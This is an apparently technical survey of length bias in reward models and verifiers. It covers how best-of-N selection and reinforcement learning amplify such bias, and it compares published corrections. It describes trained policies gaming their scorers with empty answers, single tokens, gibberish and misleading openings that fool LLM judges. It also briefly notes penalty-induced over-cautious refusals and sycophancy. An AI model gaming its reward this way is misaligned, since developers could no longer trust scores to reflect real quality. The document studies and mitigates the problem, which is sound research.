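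Edited text may also look unusual to a scorer that learned from natural answers. Padding can break the flow of a solution, and a language model's rewrites have their own style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) checks a benchmark's data by testing whether a simple classifier can tell preferred from rejected responses using only common function words, or features such as sentence length and punctuation. For a length test, we could train the same kind of classifier to tell edited answers from originals, leaving out features that directly measure length. If it succeeds, the scorer may be able to tell them apart too.

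The second check is to run every response through the same paraphraser and score them all again. If the short answers no longer score higher, traces of the first edit probably caused the preference. If they still do, that explanation is less likely, although paraphrasing may not have removed every trace.

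## What happens when outputs are selected or trained by a biased scorer

A scorer's slight preference for short outputs can make the selected outputs much shorter, because selection keeps only the highest scores. Suppose a model's answers to a question have jointly normal scores and lengths with a correlation of −0.3, and the lengths have a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens. Length then accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores, and the shorter of two random answers scores higher 60% of the time. But if we sample 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score, it will on average be about 1,060 tokens shorter than a random answer.

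### How the shift grows with N

Write $\mu$ for the average length, $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, $\rho$ for the correlation and $Z$ for the score in standard units. Under a joint normal distribution, the length of an answer is $\mu + \rho\sigma Z$ plus a random part that is independent of the score. Choosing the highest score raises $Z$ but leaves the average of the random part at zero, so

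$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{chosen}}] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,M_N,$$

where $M_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For $N = 16$, $M_N$ is 1.766, and −0.3 × 2,000 × 1.766 is about −1,060.

| Candidates (N) | $M_N$ | Average change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −339 |
| 4 | 1.03 | −618 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −1,060 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1,505 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −1,945 |

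The shift grows with $N$, but more and more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives $\sqrt{2\log N}$ as an upper bound on $M_N$, but this is close to $M_N$ only when $N$ is very large. With 16 candidates, the bound is 2.35, a third higher than $M_N$.

Reading a few of the chosen answers would probably not reveal the shift. Their lengths still have a standard deviation of about 1,940 tokens, and roughly 30% of them are longer than the original average.

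If quality is unrelated to length among the candidates, bias causes the whole shift, but best-of-N still achieves about 95% of the quality improvement that the same scorer would give without its length preference. More of this improvement is lost when longer answers to the same question are better, as in the earlier two-question example.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the normal model, quality also improves in proportion to $M_N$, so adding candidates never hurts. Real scorers can behave differently, because best-of-N depends on the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the choice as a contest between the upper tails of the score distributions of correct and incorrect outputs.

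For example, let 60% of a model's outputs be correct. Another 39% are ordinary wrong answers, which score below every correct one. The last 1% are nearly empty, and the scorer mistakenly ranks them above everything else. Best-of-N picks a correct output if the sample contains at least one correct output and no nearly empty ones, which has probability $0.99^N - 0.39^N$:

| Candidates (N) | Chance of choosing a correct output |
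|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 16 | 85% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

This scorer has an AUROC of 0.975, so it would look excellent on a standard test. It works well when choosing among five candidates, but with 256 it nearly always picks an empty answer.

The same paper shows that normally distributed scores can also produce such a decline if the scores of incorrect outputs vary widely enough. A brevity bias could contribute when incorrect outputs vary more in length than correct ones, because it would spread out the incorrect outputs' scores. The paper also derives a warning sign for oversampling that requires scores but no correctness labels. The sign is designed for cases where the scores of correct and incorrect outputs form separate groups, and the paper leaves open what to do when incorrect outputs score higher on average.

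### Reinforcement learning moves the outputs themselves

Best-of-N can only select from what the model already generates. In reinforcement learning, each new batch of samples comes from the updated model (usually called the policy), so an output too rare to appear in any best-of-N sample can become the typical answer after a few hundred updates.

Developers often limit this drift with a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The policy that maximises the average score minus this penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to $\exp(r_\theta/\beta)$. In the normal model, this changes the average length by

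$$\frac{\rho\,\sigma\,\sigma_r}{\beta},$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $\sigma_r$ is 1, the average answer gets 600 tokens shorter at $\beta = 1$ and 2,400 tokens shorter at $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the formula gives 6,000 tokens, more than many answers contain, so the normal model would no longer apply. Without a penalty, the formula sets no limit at all.

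Some training algorithms also enlarge small preferences. GRPO, a common one, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four correct answers get 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only their lengths explain the differences, GRPO turns these scores into 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. In a group with two correct answers at 0.99 and 0.97 and two incorrect ones at 0.03 and 0.01, the results are 1.02, 0.98, −0.98 and −1.02. So a small length preference can determine the whole update when the answers are all correct or all incorrect, though it hardly matters in a mixed group.

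The policy also moves to outputs that were not in the scorer's training data, where no label constrained its scores. The clearest case of a policy picking up a scorer's length preference is Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiment, where training with the length-balanced reward model shortened the answers. Other runs have also ended with far shorter answers, but for various reasons.

### Random errors and consistent errors

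Training can work well with an inaccurate verifier. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, financial and legal questions. Twelve prompted language models served as verifiers, checking each answer against weighted criteria. Three stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the trained Qwen3 models.

Verifiers that agreed more closely with the stronger models did not always produce better policies. On the full set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B had an F1 score of 0.81 for agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 0.37, whereas Grok 4.20 had an agreement score of 0.71 and its policy scored 0.46. The inexpensive Gemma 4 26B produced policies that averaged only one point out of 100 below the best available, although Plesner and colleagues chose it after seeing the training results.

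In one run, LFM2 24B graded the 1.7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, and the average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. After training, the model scored 0.03 on the full set of questions, down from 0.29 before. LFM2's agreement with the stronger models was close to chance. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with the same verifier scored 0.34, about the same as before training (0.33).

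This collapse is not evidence of a learned brevity bias. Nobody had trained LFM2 on correctness labels for this task, and the researchers did not test whether it favored short answers or find the cause of the collapse. Perhaps LFM2's verdicts depended so little on content that a single token received as much reward as a full answer. The training also had no effective KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model.

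In the financial and legal runs, answers grew longer with every verifier. The average length rose from about 2,400 tokens in the financial runs and 1,900 in the legal runs to about 4,900 in both, close to the limit of 5,000. By then the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers. Plesner and colleagues could not tell whether the extra text was useful elaboration or a way of exploiting the reward. The criteria may favour length, since an answer that covers more points can satisfy more of them.

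How much a verifier's errors harm training depends partly on whether the policy can predict them. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work, led by Plesner, in which randomly flipping up to 20% of the verdicts on code lowered performance by only about one point. The biased judge in the earlier example is also wrong 20% of the time, but all its errors favour short answers, so it gives them an average reward of 0.80 and long answers 0.40. Random errors at the same rate would give both 0.56, so a policy would gain nothing by changing the length of its answers. Under the biased judge, it can double its average reward by switching from long answers to short ones that are no more likely to be correct.

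### Collapses caused by the algorithm and by the scorer

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) distinguished several ways training with a process verifier can fail. They trained the verifier on the human step labels in PRM800K and used its scores to train Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems.

In one failure, the policy stopped writing blank lines, which the software used to separate steps, so its whole solution counted as a single step even though it wasn't short. The training algorithm caused this by subtracting the average step reward of the other responses once for every step. For instance, if two solutions each have a total reward of 0.5 and the average step reward is 0.1, a one-step solution ends up at 0.4 and a ten-step solution at −0.5. Cheng and colleagues removed this penalty on extra steps by calculating the average per token, up to the maximum length,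 instead of per step.

A second failure involved both the algorithm and the scorer. The verifier gave high scores to steps that planned a solution, and the algorithm added up future rewards, as is usual, so writing more planning steps raised the total reward. The policy learned to plan without calculating anything. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the average benchmark score was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Using the lowest score of any solution step instead of the sum kept training stable for more than 200 training steps.

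Even then, runs that relied on the verifier alone eventually produced empty responses or irrelevant pleasantries. In one run, actual correctness fell sharply at step 270 while the verifier's scores rose. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the scorer. It reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. The remedy was to check final answers against an answer key for about 10% of the problems. With these checks, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed stable, and its average over five benchmarks reached 53.3%, compared with 48.3% when training used only answer checks, on every problem. (Most of that lead came from one competition, AMC 2023.)

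The answer checks did not prevent every collapse. In a run with another model and double the weight on the process scores, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps of the first such responses. Training with the same scorer can therefore collapse towards either empty answers or long, repetitive ones, depending on how it uses the scores.

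### Accurate verifiers that are easy to exploit

A verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers does not show how reliable it remains when its scores are used to select or train outputs. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined a rule-based answer checker with a language model that rechecked the answers the rules rejected. Training a small DeepSeek model for this rechecking raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

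They then used the original and the trained version in reinforcement learning. With the original, the policy's average accuracy on maths benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. With the trained version, it peaked at 55.6%. After about 450 iterations with the trained version, the reward rose suddenly, but GPT-4o graded a sample of the policy's answers and found no matching improvement. The policy had learned to output either a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. Because the gibberish was long, a simple preference for brevity can't explain both exploits.

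To study this weakness directly, Huang and colleagues replaced answers to about 470 problems with text designed to fool a verifier. The table shows how often four verifiers accepted three kinds of replacement:

| Verifier | Precision / recall | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 0.68 / 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, trained to verify | 0.73 / 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% |
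| General-Verifier | 0.90 / 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Training made the DeepSeek model more accurate but easier to fool with symbols and misleading openings, though harder to fool with gibberish. General-Verifier and xVerify-3B have the same precision, but only xVerify resists all three attacks. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the other three write out their reasoning first, which misleading text can disrupt. In a further experiment, reinforcement learning with a verifier that gives direct verdicts showed no sign of exploitation.

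Prompted judges can also approve answers with almost no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) when a policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only a phrase that announces a solution, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept approving these responses even though it had the correct answer for comparison.

The researchers then gave a range of judges ten such inputs, including single punctuation marks and a blank space. On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B approved them 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet less than 1%. These results show that a judge can fail badly on inputs far shorter than any serious attempt, and a policy that gains from brevity would end up producing such inputs. They don't show that a judge would prefer the shorter of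 two correct answers, and because the models date from 2024 and 2025, the rates are weak evidence about current judges.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 20,000 opening sentences, cut from longer solutions and labelled incorrect, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The verifier's approval rate on ten test inputs fell to nearly zero, though none of them appeared in the training data. Agreement with human judgements stayed high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). But every added example was both short and incorrect, so the verifier could also have learned to reject short answers that are correct, and its accuracy on those needs a separate check.

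### Testing on outputs optimised against the scorer

Outputs optimised against a scorer provide a further out-of-distribution test, and selection is the cheapest way to produce them. We can sample, say, 64 answers to each question, grade them all with an independent check, and see how the chosen answer changes as N grows. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) describes how to do this without drawing new samples for each N. If the scorer ranks $K$ answers from lowest to highest, and $q_i$ is the independent grade of the answer in position $i$, the expected grade under best-of-$n$ is

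$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{K} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{K}{n}}\; q_i.$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $i$ is the highest-ranked in a random group of $n$. For example, suppose the scorer ranks four answers and only the middle two are correct. The expected success rate is 50% when the scorer picks from one candidate, 50% from two, 25% from three and 0% from four. Replacing the grades with token counts in the same formula shows how selection changes length.

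Reinforcement learning is a harder test of a verifier because it can find outputs that sampling would miss. At each saved checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had the policy answer 1,000 training questions and compared the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's judgments. A growing gap between the two shows that the policy is exploiting the verifier, provided that GPT-4o doesn't share the verifier's weaknesses. AUROC is less useful here because a collapsed policy may produce no correct answers, but the share of incorrect answers that the verifier accepts can still be measured.

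Developers should track the spread of output lengths as well as the average. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on its own majority answers instead of a verifier's scores and found that the spread narrowed before performance fell. The standard deviation of length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens with true labels but dropped to between 400 and 650 with majority answers. Checks have to be frequent, since the model's collapse into repetition took only five steps.

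Shorter answers after training don't by themselves show that the scorer caused the change, because the algorithm, a token limit or a deliberate length penalty could have the same effect. A control run with the same settings but an exact answer check as the reward would help separate these causes. A verifier that passes with one policy may fail with another, as LFM2 did with the smaller Qwen3 model. Once developers add the exploited outputs to the verifier's training data, those outputs no longer test it on anything new, so developers have to train a fresh policy against the revised verifier to test it.

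## Correcting the bias and checking that it is gone

Developers can correct a length preference by changing the training data, the model or the finished scores. Most published corrections target a preference for long outputs, but many work in either direction. Each assumes that a certain amount of the link between length and score is a mistake. If that assumption is wrong, the correction can replace one length preference with the opposite one.

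### Changing the training data

The running example has 400 correct and 100 incorrect short answers, and 200 correct and 300 incorrect long ones. If length and correctness were unrelated and the totals stayed the same, the four numbers would be 300, 200, 300 and 200. A developer can get this balance without discarding anything, by weighting each answer in the loss:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
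| Short | 300/400 = 0.75 | 200/100 = 2 |
| Long | 300/200 = 1.5 | 200/300 = 0.67 |

With these weights, length predicts nothing across the data set, and a length-only scorer can do no better than output 0.6 for every answer.

The same weights can create a new bias within questions. When we split these answers between an easy and a hard question earlier, long answers were correct 5 percentage points more often than short ones on each question. After weighting, the gap is 12 points on the easy question (100% for long answers and 88% for short ones) and 34 points on the hard one (43% and 9%). A scorer that can tell the two questions apart would learn to favour long answers far more than it should. Balancing each question separately avoids this, but the easy question has no incorrect long answers to weight.

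The developer then has to add examples. Adding 167 incorrect short answers and 250 correct long ones would make 60% of the answers correct at both lengths across the whole set. Developers can easily make incorrect short answers by cutting them from longer solutions, as in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, but correct long answers take more work because someone has to check them. If one strong model writes all the correct long answers, the verifier may learn to recognise that model's style.

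Counterfactual pairs address the problem more directly. With correct/incorrect labels, both versions of an answer simply get the same label. With preference data, the developer can train the reward model to treat the two versions as a tie. If $d$ is the long version's score minus the short version's, the loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(d) + \log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

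which is smallest when $d = 0$. The pull towards zero is weak for small biases. If the long version scores 0.4 lower, the loss is 0.713, compared with a minimum of 0.693, so a handful of such pairs will not do much.

An ordinary accuracy test may also not show the benefit. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shen and colleagues, who fine-tuned a reward model on contrasting instructions. Accuracy on preference tests changed by at most one point, yet human raters found the policy trained with the new reward model more useful (57.8% compared with 50.9%). The experiment was a single run and concerned consistency rather than length.

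Changing what the labels measure is another option, as error-density training showed for MetricX.

### Separating length from quality inside the model

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts two output layers, or heads, on one language model. Training pushes the first head's score to correlate with output length and the second's to predict preferences without that correlation. Developers then use only the second head's score.

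Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that the right length depends on the question. Their method, ALBM, keeps both heads. Write $r_q$ for the quality head's score, $r_\ell$ for the length head's score, $\ell$ for the number of tokens and $\rho$ for the correlation within a training batch. One term of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = |\rho(r_q, \ell)| - \rho(r_\ell, \ell),$$

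and another pushes the weights of the two heads towards being orthogonal. A third head reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + g(x)\,r_\ell(x,y).$$

A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old can get a larger $g(x)$ than a question about a single fact. Since $r_\ell$ rises with length, a prompt that calls for brevity needs a negative $g(x)$. The extra heads add only 0.75% to the time to score an output.

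A correlation detects only the straight-line part of a relationship. If scores rise up to 100 tokens and fall after that, the two slopes can cancel, leaving a correlation of zero in a scorer that clearly responds to length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, fit the whole curve instead. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains a small network $f$ to predict the reward from length alone. It then continues training the reward model with the loss

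$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + |\rho(r, f(\ell))|.$$

Training switches between the two networks every eight steps so that $f$ can track the changing reward model. The fitted rewards rose steadily with length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

To see the effect on accuracy, they separated test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. These are the results with Gemma2-9B as the underlying model:

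| Method | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM narrowed the gap from 24 points to 8 and lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points. In best-of-8 selection with the Gemma model, it reduced the average length of the chosen answers from 179 tokens to 123 and raised the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers, from 62.9% to 66.7%.

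The method treats any part of the reward that length can predict as bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that people may want the detail that makes some answers longer. Similarly, when a verifier is trained on reasoning models' answers, the long answers may really be wrong more often.

### Correcting a finished scorer

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* needs no retraining and no labels. It subtracts from each score the average score of outputs of about the same length:

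$$r^*(x,y) = r(x,y) - \hat b(\ell), \qquad \hat b(\ell) = \text{average of } r \text{ over outputs with length within } d \text{ of } \ell.$$

A refined version replaces the plain average with a line fitted to nearby points, giving more weight to the nearest lengths and less to outliers. Across 33 reward models, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 points and cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points but left the correlation at 0.21.

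The method assumes that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero, whatever their lengths. This is false in the running example, where 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones are correct. If a perfect scorer gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones, the correction subtracts 0.8 from short answers and 0.4 from long ones, leaving short correct answers with 0.2 and long correct answers with 0.6. Correct answers still outrank incorrect ones, but the scorer now has a verbosity bias, because a policy trained on these scores would gain 0.4 by writing a longer answer that is no more correct. The paper lets users subtract only part of the average when the assumption fails, but they have to know how much to subtract.

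Fein and colleagues change the scorer's internal activations. Let $h$ be the vector that the last layer produces just before the reward head turns it into a score. They average $h$ over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same questions, take the difference as the length direction $p$, and remove it:

$$p = \frac{\bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{verbose}} - \bar h_{\text{concise}} \rVert}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

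Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the whole component of $h$ along $p$. If the reward head is linear with weights $w$, the score changes by $-(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$. This cancels a penalty of 0.5 per unit along $p$ just as it cancels a bonus of 0.5, so nobody has to specify whether the bias favours short or long answers. The direction includes whatever distinguishes padded answers from concise ones, which may be redundancy as well as length. On the paper's maths questions, removing it narrowed the gap between verbose and concise correct answers for models biased either way. The same technique worked for hedging and answer position, but sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles were harder to remove.

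Lamparth and colleagues compared the two methods on the five reward models from that study. (Three people worked on both papers, so they were testing their own method against a rival.) Each reward model chose among answers to AlpacaEval instructions with and without a correction. The win rates compare the corrected model's choices with the uncorrected model's, again adjusting for length:

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts: uncorrected | Direction removed | Average subtracted | Win rate: direction removed | Win rate: average subtracted |
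|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |

Removing the direction brought every correlation closer to zero and improved the choices of four models. The exception was the AllenAI model, the only one that originally favoured shorter answers. Removing most of that preference made its choices worse, so a smaller correlation did not guarantee better selection. Perhaps the short answers it had been choosing were better, or the direction carried other useful information.

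On GSM8K, removing the direction raised the DeBERTa model's best-of-N accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the others by at most 0.2 points. Subtracting the average lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. It also produced the preference mentioned earlier for longer answers to the same question, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.15 in the four newer models. A likely reason is that hard questions make the pooled average fall with length, so subtracting it rewards length within each question, as the pooled weights did in the two-question example.

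### When the correction goes too far

Bu and colleagues compared their method with ODIN and with Singhal and colleagues' balancing of preference pairs. They trained reward models on WebGPT, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model:

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failures, length-sensitive pairs | Failures, length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
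| Balancing | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Balancing and ODIN nearly removed the correlation, but accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points, and failures on length-sensitive pairs more than doubled.

Bu and colleagues describe length-sensitive questions as those where users want a long answer, but they sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, rather than by the question alone. If the length-sensitive pairs are those in which the longer answer won, a scorer that always chose the longer answer would never fail on them. Removing any verbosity bias would then raise the failure rate, even if the correction were exactly right. The doubling of that rate is therefore weaker evidence of overcorrection than it looks. The loss of overall accuracy is better evidence, though the uncorrected model's bias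 toward length may have helped it match annotators who simply liked long answers.

The trained policies provide a separate check. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning, 261 after training with the uncorrected reward model and 125 after training with the balanced one. GPT-4o preferred the uncorrected model's policy to the balanced one in 45% of comparisons and the reverse in 25%. ODIN's policy averaged 206 tokens and lost by 31% to 28%, while ALBM's averaged 228 tokens and won by 37% to 28%. GPT-4o may also be biased toward long answers, but the balanced model overcorrected, since training with it made answers much shorter than they were at the start.

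ALBM probably still leans towards the longer answer within pairs, although its correlation of −0.02 suggests no length preference. It fails 17 points more often on length-neutral pairs than on length-sensitive ones. Balancing and ODIN have a gap of 6 or 7 points in the other direction.

They also tested how much each reward model relied on length by lengthening the preferred answer and shortening the rejected one, then doing the reverse. They report the absolute difference between the two accuracies. This measure gives the same result for a brevity bias and a verbosity bias of equal strength, so anyone checking for overcorrection needs the signed difference.

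### Removed, moved or overcorrected

A correction can achieve its stated aim and still leave the policy exploiting a different feature. For example, if the reward no longer favors length, the policy may gain reward by sounding more confident. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". Their paper, which first appeared in May 2026, classifies corrections by comparing two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. Let $\Delta J$ be the change in average true quality from the first policy to the second, and $\Delta_j$ the change in the average of another spurious feature $j$, such as stated confidence.

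| True quality | No other spurious feature changes | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises ($\Delta J > 0$) | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same ($\Delta J = 0$) | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls ($\Delta J < 0$) | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

"Overcorrection" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere because it excludes cases where another spurious feature changes. Another class covers methods whose results depend on the data used to estimate the correction. For example, a length correction might succeed when fitted to human ratings but fail when fitted to a language model's ratings.

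Their central result is that no score computed on a fixed audit set can always distinguish these outcomes, which they prove with a small example. Each answer is described by three numbers, called length $L$, confidence $C$ and quality $Q$. The original reward is $L + C + Q$, the corrected reward is $C + Q$, and the true reward is $Q$. In the audit set, the three numbers are uncorrelated and normally distributed. These choices fix every audit score, including accuracy against the true reward.

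What remains free is the model that will be trained. In its own answers, length may go with confidence or quality to any degree. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training on a linear reward with coefficients $c$ moves the average answer to $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ holds the correlations in the starting model's answers. Dropping length from the reward therefore changes the outcome by

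$$\Delta_C = -\frac{\Sigma_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\Sigma_{LQ}}{\beta}.$$

Four starting models then give four outcomes (with $\beta = 1$):

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
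| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Adding questions or features to the audit set doesn't help, because the missing information concerns the starting model's own answers.

In the example's harmful case, confidence falls, which is not quite what the word "substitution" suggests, but the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, in either direction. Reversing the sign of the length–confidence correlation makes confidence rise by 0.5 and leaves the quality column unchanged, so the argument still holds.

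The theorem proves that audit scores can fail, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. An audit score is therefore useful evidence about the policy, but a poor basis for concluding that a bias is gone.

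The theorem also requires an audit set that differs from the starting model's output. If the audit answers instead come from that model and $\beta$ is known, one can weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate the effect of training. This method fails when training favours answers that the starting model almost never writes, as in the collapses described earlier.

They show that testing both trained policies' outputs is sufficient. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the classes consist of changes in quality and features on exactly those outputs. The practical difficulty is measuring true quality. Answer keys make this feasible for much of mathematics, but open-ended chat needs human raters or a judge that does not share the reward model's biases.

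A change in the scale of the scores can also mislead. Halving every score leaves all rankings, and therefore ranking accuracy, unchanged. But under a KL penalty it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less. A correction that happens to shrink the scores may therefore appear to remove a bias when it has only weakened the training.

### What a length penalty did to a chat model

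Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on general chat prompts, with the larger Skywork-Llama reward model and the reward

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens in } y}{100}.$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, every 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points. This penalty in effect gives the reward model a brevity bias of known size, so the experiment also shows how such a bias can affect a policy.

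| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (open answers) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

At the highest penalty, the model wrote 17% less than it did with no penalty, reported slightly higher confidence and answered far fewer trivia questions correctly. Its confidence also became less reliable for predicting which answers were right. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed level, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty changed none of these measures much, so the penalty probably caused the changes.

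The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points. This makes the claim that the policy moved from exploiting length to exploiting confidence less certain than the finding that it got worse at trivia. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on stated confidence in the new policy's answers, and they did not count refusals. They also did not measure overall quality on the chat prompts, where the shorter answers might have been fine.

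The drop in accuracy is also uncertain. Its 95% interval at $\lambda = 8$ is 29% to 52%, so the four seeds probably differed a lot. The results at $\lambda = 4$ are at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The experiment used one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

A length penalty would plausibly raise the policy's expressed confidence, because hedging takes words. This would add to reward models' existing bias against hedging. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty.

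Other features can also correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controls for the model and the prompt. A preference for short replies could therefore encourage sycophancy. In the training experiment, though, the penalty did not significantly affect how often the model abandoned an answer after a user objected.

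Earlier work suggests that training with a length penalty may also push models toward over-cautious refusals. Miao and colleagues used a penalty of the same form with three other models, and quality still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to these refusals and gave examples, but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

### Thirty papers against a strict standard

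Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none was reported with enough evidence to count as a successful mitigation. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, though for two of those five the drop appeared only in the new re-tests. Another twelve were reported to improve quality on trained or selected outputs, but were not checked against a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen were not tested for quality on such outputs.

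Twelve papers offer evidence on whether a correction improved the outputs, and thirteen offer none. If we also require evidence on whether anything else changed, no paper qualifies. Lamparth and colleagues say that harmful substitution remains possible even in the twelve, although their own definition rules it out when quality rises. Their objection makes sense only if the reported win rates are unreliable measures of quality. Win rates are often unreliable because the judges have their own length biases.

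The standard for a clean success is also hard to meet. Taken literally, it requires that no other spurious feature change at all, but any real training run will change some of them. The paper therefore allows a margin for noise. No list of spurious features can be complete, so researchers can claim at most that none of the features they measured changed by more than that margin.

Their own experiments would probably not pass these checks. They recommend testing at least two starting models, but the length-penalty experiment used one. The re-test of the two corrections did not measure confidence or sycophancy, so it cannot distinguish overcorrection from substitution where quality fell. Their count of failures is also strict, since they include the method by Fein and colleagues among the five because it failed on one of five reward models.

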